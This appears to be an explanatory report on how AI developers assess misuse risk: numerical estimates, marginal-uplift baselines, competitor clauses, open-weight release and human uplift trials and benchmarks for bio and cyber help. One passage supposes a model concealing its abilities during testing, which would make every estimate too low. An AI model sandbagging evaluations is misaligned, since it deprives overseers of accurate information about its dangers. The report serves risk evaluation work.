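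The estimates also differ from the residual risk that a developer has to judge, because the researchers assumed that attackers had full use of the model's abilities, without safeguards, and that defenders didn't improve their protection in response. They suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A developer could estimate that chance from its own red-teaming, and would need it before using the method to decide on a release.

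### Whether to put numbers on rare catastrophes

Other industries already have numerical limits on how often rare disasters may happen. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets this requirement and check each other's calculations, which they couldn't do if the requirement were only that the risk be "acceptable".

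Numbers also make wrong predictions easier to identify. If an assessor predicts that a model will increase the damage from an attack tenfold and the damage hardly changes, the assessor has to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any outcome. By comparing their estimates, two people who disagree about whether a model is dangerous may also discover that they agree about its abilities and disagree only about how many people would try to misuse it.

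Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps helps counter the tendency, which also affects brainstorming, to judge detailed stories likelier than they are. But the result can be too low, because an attacker who fails at one step may find a way around it. Murray and colleagues left out an allowance for routes they hadn't thought of, to keep the calculation simple.

The main objection is that there is too little evidence about the worst cases. Aviation regulators have records of millions of flights, but AI assessors have no past catastrophes to count. When Anterola and colleagues applied a similar method to biological weapons in July 2026, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. They used the method to list the missing evidence instead. That list is useful, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model.

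The inputs can be uncertain even for cybercrime, which happens every day. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. If a model increased cybercrime losses by 1%, the added losses would be $5 billion a year on the global estimate and less than $0.2 billion on the FBI's count. Anterola and colleagues sensibly treat the FBI figure as a minimum. Most of their other inputs, including the chances of success, are their own illustrative guesses.

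Extreme events, the only kind OpenAI's framework covers, are a further difficulty. Murray and colleagues asked experts about averages, and people find it hard to allow for a very rare attack that does enormous damage. If 999 attacks out of 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion, the average is about $11 million, and about $10 million of that comes from a single attack that an expert might never have seen. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total risk in such cases, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

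A precise figure can also hide a systematic error. If a model concealed its abilities during testing, every estimate based on its benchmark scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues have not yet included this possibility in their calculation, but they expect it to outweigh all the other uncertainties.

People may also take the numbers too seriously. A chart with a dollar figure looks more authoritative than the word "High", and a company that wanted to release a model could choose assumptions that gave an acceptably low total. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact results at this stage. They think comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps with most, are more reliable than the totals.

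Numerical scores are most justifiable where attacks are common enough to provide a baseline, as with ransomware, and much less so for risks such as an engineered pandemic. For those risks, a developer could still publish its estimate of each factor, with a range, and say which estimates are guesses, without basing any decision on the result of multiplying them. This would be less satisfying than a single figure, but it would give critics specific estimates to challenge.

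Murray and colleagues want to test their method by publishing predictions before uplift trials and comparing them with the results. Accurate predictions would show that experts can predict how much a model helps people with a task, but would not show whether they can predict how many people would attempt an attack.

### What official guidance requires

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree, under its safety and security chapter, to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each *systemic risk*, a category that includes chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. They can express the estimates in numbers, words or a mixture of the two, and can use a risk matrix. A company could therefore comply by calling an attack "unlikely" and its impact "high". Companies also agree to use model capabilities to define the tiers for accepting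 or rejecting a risk, so capability thresholds remain central.

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST recommends that developers identify who might misuse a model and how, assess the impact, and measure and manage the risk before release. It doesn't require them to calculate a numerical probability.

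State laws focus on severity. Anterola and colleagues explain that California and New York require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, with cut-offs close to the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in OpenAI's legal companion document. California's damage figure applies to a single incident, so a company can't compare it directly with an estimate of expected harm per year. In the invented example, the expected harm stays below $1 billion even with the model, but each successful attack would cause $1 billion of damage.

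None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Three of the review's authors also worked on the cyber study, so they already favoured numerical estimates, but anyone can check the finding against the published frameworks. The review didn't cover the reports that companies issue with individual models, and companies may also give regulators estimates that they don't publish.

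## Choosing the baseline for marginal uplift

An uplift figure means little unless the developer states what the attacker would use without the new model. A fourfold improvement over last month's best model would be alarming, but the same improvement over the tools of several years ago might already be available from existing models.

### Three possible baselines

Suppose someone with basic training in biology has an 8% chance of completing a harmful project with help from a new model. The model's uplift depends on the baseline to which that 8% is compared.

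| What the person has without the new model | Chance of success without it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 4 | 6 points |
| Today's internet, without AI | 4% | 2 | 4 points |
| Today's internet and the models already released | 6% | 1.33 | 2 points |

The new model is equally capable in every row. A company that wanted to sound reassuring could accurately report the bottom row, and a critic could accurately report the top one.

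A 2021 baseline stays fixed, so assessors can compare models released years apart. But it also counts progress that has nothing to do with AI. In the example, two of the six points come from sources such as newer scientific papers and cheaper equipment. The baseline is also hard to recreate in an experiment, because participants would need the internet as it was in 2021.

Comparing the model with today's internet without AI separates the effect of AI from that of other progress. Murray and colleagues used a similar baseline, drawn mainly from records of past attacks. Such a baseline is getting harder to construct because search engines now show AI-written answers and recent crime records include attacks in which criminals used AI.

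Including already available models in the baseline gives the best estimate of what one more release would change. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "post-AI" baseline, as opposed to a "pre-AI" baseline that leaves out modern AI systems. Its review of developers' safety policies found that the policies did not consistently specify which kind they used.

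A developer using a post-AI baseline still has to decide which models to include. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is unclear whether a company should count its own existing systems or only its competitors'. If it counts its own, each release makes the next one look less significant. It is also unclear whether to count models that competitors will probably release soon. A new model adds less risk if an equally capable rival is due next month, but the rival's developer could use the same reasoning.

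### When ratios and differences mislead

A ratio can make a tiny risk sound large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that 5% more heart-attack deaths would be much worse than 5% more shark-attack deaths. In a country with 100,000 heart-attack deaths and 10 shark-attack deaths a year, a 5% increase would mean 5,000 more deaths from heart attacks but fewer than one more from shark attacks. The paper therefore recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms.

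Ratios also don't work when nobody succeeds without the model, because they would require dividing by zero. This can easily happen in a small experiment on a difficult task. And a ratio measured in one group of people may not apply to another. A model that raises beginners' chances fourfold, from 2% to 8%, can't do the same for experts who already succeed 40% of the time.

The difference between success rates with and without the model can mislead when testers measure only part of an attack. Suppose a model raises the chance of completing one step from 40% to 80% but doesn't help with the other steps, and the attacker has a 5% chance of completing all of those. The chance of completing the whole attack then rises from 2% to 4%. It doubles, as it did for the single step, but the increase is 2 percentage points instead of 40.

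A small difference in success rates can also mean a serious risk. An increase of two percentage points is 20 more successes in every 1,000 attempts, and each success could kill thousands of people.

Developers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the chance of success both with and without the model. Readers can then calculate the ratio and the difference.

### How small increases add up

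A post-AI baseline changes with every release, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one. If five successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success to 1.3 times what it was with the previous model, the chance after the fifth release would be about 3.7 times what it was before the first.

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 |
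| 2 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 4.4% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 1.7 |

Five releases that each raise the chance of success 1.3-fold raise it about 3.7-fold in total (1.3⁵). If a company required extra safeguards only for models that raised the chance at least 1.5-fold over the previous model, none of the five would need them. If the company instead compared each model with the original 2%, the second release would already need them.

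*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. It says most mature safety-critical industries instead judge whether a system's risk is acceptable against a stable baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It describes comparing a new model with other models as useful but not enough on its own.

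Blocking the fifth release wouldn't remove the risk from the first four, so a post-AI baseline is useful for estimating the effect of a single decision. But that baseline is a poor basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable overall. The risk from earlier releases also isn't always permanent, because companies can withdraw older models or strengthen their safeguards unless they have published the weights.

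A sensible approach is to use a fixed baseline to decide when a model needs safeguards, and a current one to estimate what its release would add.

### The two baselines in OpenAI's framework

For its High threshold in biology and chemistry, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. If existing models had already raised the success rate to 6%, a new model that raised it to 8% would still be compared with the 2021 rate rather than with 6%.

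OpenAI uses a different baseline when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence about those models' safeguards. The baseline includes only "non-OpenAI deployments", so OpenAI can't use its own previous release to make the next one look safer. Two companies could still make each other's releases look safer if each included the other's latest model in its baseline.

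The other thresholds use less consistent baselines. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI measures High against its researchers' productivity in 2024. For cybersecurity, High means removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but OpenAI gives no date for "existing". On a literal reading, a model might not reach this threshold if a rival had already removed the same bottlenecks.

### Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release

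OpenAI also has a clause for cases where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It reasons that this could greatly increase the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
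- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but a rival's release would not be enough, because OpenAI would still have to meet all three conditions.

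This could start a race to the bottom, in which each company cites another's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. OpenAI's third condition addresses this by keeping OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. Suppose three companies each stop 90% of the attackers who try to misuse their models, and one drops to 50%. The other two could then drop to 51% and still be more protective than the company that moved first. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, warns that a single defector could lead many others to lower their protections at the same time.

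The first condition is a stronger protection if OpenAI applies it strictly. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 50% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 90%. If attackers try both models, and success with one is independent of success with the other, 55% of them get help from at least one. If OpenAI then weakened its safeguards so that they stopped only 60%, that share would rise to 70%. But if everyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards could also get past the rival's, the share would stay at 50% either way. OpenAI therefore needs to know how many attackers could get past both companies' safeguards, and it doesn't explain how it would find out.

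*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Harmful accidents, such as bad health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users, so a company's carelessness adds to the harm even if a rival is careless too. Most of those accidents fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the paper finds that other risks could also increase.

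Companies have a financial reason to relax safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it needs. A rival without such monitoring would have lower costs. OpenAI has recently become more cautious, though. In November 2026, it said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

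The three conditions may leave a loophole. They apply when OpenAI changes the level of safeguards it requires, but the Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models in every decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore make the group more willing to accept a risk without OpenAI announcing a change. OpenAI's legal companion document has no similar clause about rivals. OpenAI says there that it won't release a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels, but doesn't say whether a rival's release can affect what is acceptable.

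### How other companies treat rivals' models

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind has also taken rivals into account. Stelling and colleagues found that the third version of its framework formally allows it to use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify releasing a model. They lowered its score for defining risk tolerance partly for this reason. Google DeepMind updated its announcement of that version in April 2026, so the finding may not describe its current policy.

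The Anthropic policy in force in 2025 also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. Meta's 2025 framework took rivals into account by requiring that a model be rated Critical only if it could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Both companies revised their policies in 2026.

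Some critics reject this reasoning altogether. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls marginal risk an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month. If ten other laboratories were equally careless, the chance that at least one of them caused a pandemic in a given month would be about 9.6%. Adding the first laboratory would raise it to about 10.5%. That laboratory's marginal risk, calculated honestly, would be about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as if it were the only one, so the calculation would give it very little excuse.

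Marginal risk can look smallest when overall risk is highest. A comment on *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical case in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Together they make a disaster 99.2% likely, but without any one of them the chance would still be 96%. Each developer could truthfully say that it added only 3.2 percentage points. This is a good reason to report absolute risk as well.

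### The debate over open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, monitor how people use them, or stop people from removing the safeguards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessors should judge these *open-weight models* by how much they increase the risk of misuse compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search.

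One argument for measuring marginal uplift is that people can already do many of the things they might use an open model to do. For example, criminals can write convincing fraudulent emails without one, and spam filters and banks' security checks stop some of the fraud. If these defences work equally well against AI-written emails, a model that improves the writing may add little risk. Showing that a model can write such an email therefore doesn't show that releasing it would be dangerous.

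Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing this, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

1. Specify the threat model.
2. Assess the existing risk without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence about the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Assess how difficult it would be to defend against that added risk.
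6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven types of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought the debate was so contentious partly because these studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

This is a strong criticism of the research, but weak evidence doesn't show that the risk is low. People who think a mistake could be catastrophic may want evidence of safety before a release, which nobody can reverse. Some of the 25 authors worked at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and others worked at universities and nonprofits.

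Some of the evidence is also out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave automated detection of software flaws as an example of low marginal risk. Models have since become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Constantin, OpenAI had concluded by August 2026 that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Kapoor and colleagues had anticipated that marginal risk would change as models and defences evolved.

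*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects to deciding whether to release an open-weight model by comparing it with the developer's previous open release, which it calls a "slippery slope". Small increases adding up is a worse problem for open models because each model stays available and permanently raises the baseline for the next.

Comparing an open model with a closed one can also mislead assessors if they look only at ability. Suppose both models could raise an attacker's chance of success to 8%, but the closed model's safeguards keep it at 4% in practice. Publishing the open model's weights would then add four percentage points, even though the open model is no more capable than one already on the market. The baseline should be the help attackers can actually get from the closed model with its safeguards in place.

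### The 2026 framework for open-weight models

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues still use marginal risk but combine it with worst-case testing. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues agree with Kapoor and colleagues that a model adds little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply elsewhere. They say most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

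For worst-case testing, they want developers to modify a model as an attacker might and then measure its abilities, as OpenAI did before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. They also argue that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can control its use.

Tse and colleagues base the amount of scrutiny an open model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standardised evaluations, and one well below them needs only lighter measures.

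This saves effort, but the baseline rises as closed models improve. A model that would once have needed intensive evaluation could then qualify for lighter treatment, even if its own abilities were still dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this with "red lines", fixed limits on unacceptable outcomes. If a model crosses one, the developer should suspend its release, however capable the closed models are. They also acknowledge that small increases can add up over successive releases, and recommend periodically reviewing whether the thresholds should change.

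One recommendation is that developers consider gradual release instead of choosing only between publishing the weights and keeping them private. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company gave more people access through an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives a developer time to find out how much the model adds beyond existing tools while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

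## Measuring uplift

After choosing a baseline, a developer has to find out how much further people get with the model than without it. It can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so it always measures a substitute, such as the quality of a written plan or success at a harmless laboratory task. Developers use three kinds of evidence.

| Method | What testers do | What a result can show | What it leaves open |
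|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Compare people who have the model with people who don't, on the same task | How much the model changed people's performance | Whether the task is close enough to a real attack |
| Proxy test | Give the model questions or exercises and score its answers | What the model can do by itself | Whether a person could make use of that ability |
| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to probe the model and judge its help | That the model can give a dangerous answer | How often other people would get such an answer, and how much it would add |

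### How an uplift trial works

In a trial, the *control group* has only the baseline tools, and the other group also has the model. Researchers assign people to the groups at random because if people chose their own group, the groups would differ in more than access to the model. For example, if the most eager biologists all chose the model, their group would probably do better even if the model didn't help.

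In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, but did no laboratory work.

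Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, since knowing might have biased them. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it, which makes sense because a real attempt would also fail at that point.

Accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither increase was *statistically significant*. A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 didn't save people time either.

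The groups were too small to support firm conclusions. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, an invented but plausible figure. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 25 is then 2 × √(2/25), or about 0.57 points, so a difference would have to be at least about 1.1 points to be statistically significant. A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To have 80% power to detect a true difference of 0.88 points, OpenAI would have needed about 80 people in each group instead of 25. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

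The experts may have gained more than the students because of their knowledge, the version of GPT-4 they used, or chance. The experts used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used one that could refuse.

Statistical significance doesn't show whether an increase is large enough to matter. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of greater concern and counted how many people reached it. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every question, but again the differences weren't significant. OpenAI concluded that researchers still needed to work out how large an effect would be meaningful.

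### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has made smaller trials part of its testing before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, describes one that Anthropic ran for its Claude 4 models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers, including OpenAI, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial 18 months earlier.

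*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of past trials. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The effects are large, but the groups were tiny. In a group of nine, one person scoring 80% instead of 20% raises the average by almost 7 percentage points.

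Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections to prevent it from helping with weapons. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give uplift to people with basic scientific training. This was a reasonable response to uncertain evidence, because waiting for proof of uplift would have meant releasing the model without those protections in the meantime.

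Anthropic continued the trials with later models. Its system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models, list a virology trial for Opus 4.5 and a creative biology trial for Opus 4.6. In April 2026 it reported a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, participants' work had an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

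The trend is worrying, but the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than the similar Opus 4.5 by a whole failure. Some of the 1.3-failure improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview could therefore also be due to chance or to differences between the participants.

By September 2026, Anthropic already treated several models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Another trial with novices would therefore do little to change the rating. Anthropic now has to judge whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. MCNAIR urged the company to run larger human trials and to work with outside organisations on new tests. Large trials will be harder to arrange with experts than with novices because there are far fewer experts to recruit.

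### A trial in a real laboratory

A person who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

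An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Network filters blocked AI tools, including AI-written search summaries, for the internet-only group. The models' safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were off.

Participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

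The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the later tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish if they had more time.

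Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those with models lost some confidence in them over the weeks. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. For the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, mistakes a novice may not notice.

### What four successes against five can show

The trial did not show that the models helped people finish the core tasks, but with only nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a real effect.

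If the models doubled a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would produce, on average, about four successes in the internet group and eight in the model group. Even then, the model group would do no better than the internet group about one time in seven, by chance. Since the internet group had five successes, the model group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant on the researchers' test.

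The model group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% *confidence interval* (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and chose the size of the trial to give 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than they had expected, and few participants succeeded. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

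The researchers therefore decided, after the trial, to also analyze the results from all five tasks together. They estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that models help at all. This analysis is more informative than the main result because it uses many more successes. But it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be, and it applies to a single task instead of the whole sequence.

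Mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help and are unlikely to have tripled their success at a typical task. The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may get better at using models. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and a model might help more or less with those steps than with the ones tested.

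### Larger effects on a computer

Novices gained much more when the work was entirely digital. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on eight sets of problems. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without models.

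Zhang and colleagues report that people were "4.16× more accurate" with models, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they rise faster than the chance of being right. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect, at roughly a 3.4-fold increase.

The models helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task in which everyone had already received the most important research paper, so a model had less to find.

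Zhang et al. and Hong et al. used models from about the same period, so newer models can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that answering a question requires only information, while growing cells also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. A developer that relied only on digital tasks could overestimate how much its model would help a novice in a laboratory.

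In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, who worked on Amazon's models, published a planning trial in which 527 participants wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Earlier trials were far smaller. One by the research organisation RAND had 15 teams and found no significant difference.

Some people planned with the model from the start, while others planned without it and then used it to improve their plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers had decided before the trial that uplift would count as "material" only if both ways of using the model produced a significant increase of at least 10% of the scale.

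Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least concerning uplift. Amazon added safeguards in response, and in a second test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

Setting the criteria in advance stopped the researchers from choosing a convenient definition after seeing the results, but their definition was strict. It required an increase of at least 10 percentage points. A model that raised the chance of a biological attack causing mass casualties from 3% to 8% would fall short, even though it more than doubled the danger. A model that helped people only when they started from scratch would not count either.

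The trial also shows that good advice does not always produce uplift. Experts rated the model's instructions as at least expert-level in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones, yet neither area showed material uplift. Participants may have found enough information on the internet, or failed to use the advice well. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are only predictions.

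Hong and colleagues' trial still seems to be the only large one run in a physical laboratory. No comparable trial appears to have tested novices with the models released in 2026.

### How a test score relates to a threshold

Because trials are slow, developers also use *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions that a computer can score. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find on the web. Several major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, which makes their results easier to compare.

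Developers use a threat model to connect a test to a threshold. For OpenAI's High threshold in biology, a threat model might identify failed experiments as a major obstacle for novices. An expert adviser could help them overcome it, so the test measures whether a model can give the advice an expert would. The developer then compares the model's score with experts' scores.

The scoring is strict. Each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and the person or model has to pick out exactly the true ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time. These are some of the results:

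| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57% |

The novice and expert scores come from Zhang and colleagues. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

A low score is more useful than a high one. A model that did much worse than the experts would probably not be a good substitute for an expert adviser. A high score means the model might be a good substitute, but it doesn't show that a novice could make anything with its help. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on this test, but their participants still struggled.

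A model's score can also mislead because it doesn't measure how well a person does with the model's help. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using models. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test, people with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%.

### Saturated tests, leaked answers and missing comparisons

In October 2024, the blog Planned Obsolescence examined three tests OpenAI had used to conclude that its o1-preview model couldn't meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Such help would have meant a High rating under the beta framework. The post argued that the tests could support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly failed them.

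| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory procedures) | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69% | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning work with DNA) | 39% | 60%, with specialist software |

o1-preview clearly did worse than experts only on the last test, and there the experts had software that it lacked. The last two scores also came from a version still in training. The published tests were therefore weak support for OpenAI's rating, though this doesn't prove the rating was wrong.

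A missing human score is a serious gap because a model that scores 69% would be well behind experts who scored 95% but slightly ahead of experts who scored 65%. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes a better comparison. In a test with the company Dyno Therapeutics, the model's average result was above the 75th percentile of leading US specialists in biology and machine learning.

Tests also lose their value as models improve. A test is *saturated* when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1, both above the company's benchmark of 0.80. A more capable model would have little room to improve on the second score. Some tests saturate below 100% because their questions contain errors. Planned Obsolescence cites a review in which only 43% of the virology questions in a popular general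 benchmark were free of errors.

A model could still score much higher than 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the test isn't saturated in this sense. But models outscored the experts long ago, so developers can no longer use it to rule out expert-level advice. They need harder tests, but MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for Anthropic's higher threshold since May 2026.

*Contamination* occurs when a model has seen the answers in training or can look them up. In a test of web research, Anthropic found 11 cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached answers in ways the test didn't intend. After Anthropic blocked the leaks, the model still got five of the 11 right, and its overall score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The effect was small, but could be much larger on a short test with published answers. People can also look up answers. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found benchmark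 questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one test early.

Keeping the questions secret reduces contamination, and there are other good reasons for secrecy when the questions cover dangerous biology. But it also makes the results harder to check. Anterola and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold when the company relies on its own private tests. Giving trusted outside testers access to the questions would help them check the results without making the questions public.

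### What expert red-teaming adds

In red-teaming, experts can follow up on a model's answers in ways that a fixed test can't. If a model gives a vague reply, a virologist can ask for the missing detail and see whether the model can supply it. Experts can also spot plausible answers that would fail in practice. Red-teaming helps to generate scenarios earlier in the process, but at this stage it provides evidence about a particular model.

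A single convincing answer in red-teaming can show that a model is able to give dangerous help, but not how much the model adds. There is usually no control group, and an expert may get good answers only by asking questions that a novice wouldn't think of. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider red-teaming valuable for finding dangerous abilities but not a stable basis for deciding whether a model gives systematic uplift.

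Finding no dangerous answers is weaker evidence than finding some, because the experts may have had too little time or asked the wrong questions. In one exercise with Mythos Preview, the reviewers found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. This is reassuring about the plans they reviewed, but other people might have written better ones.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used all three methods, including red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is better than relying on one method, since each has different weaknesses. If the results differ, the developer should find out why before averaging them or choosing the most convenient one.

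### Drawing out a model's full ability

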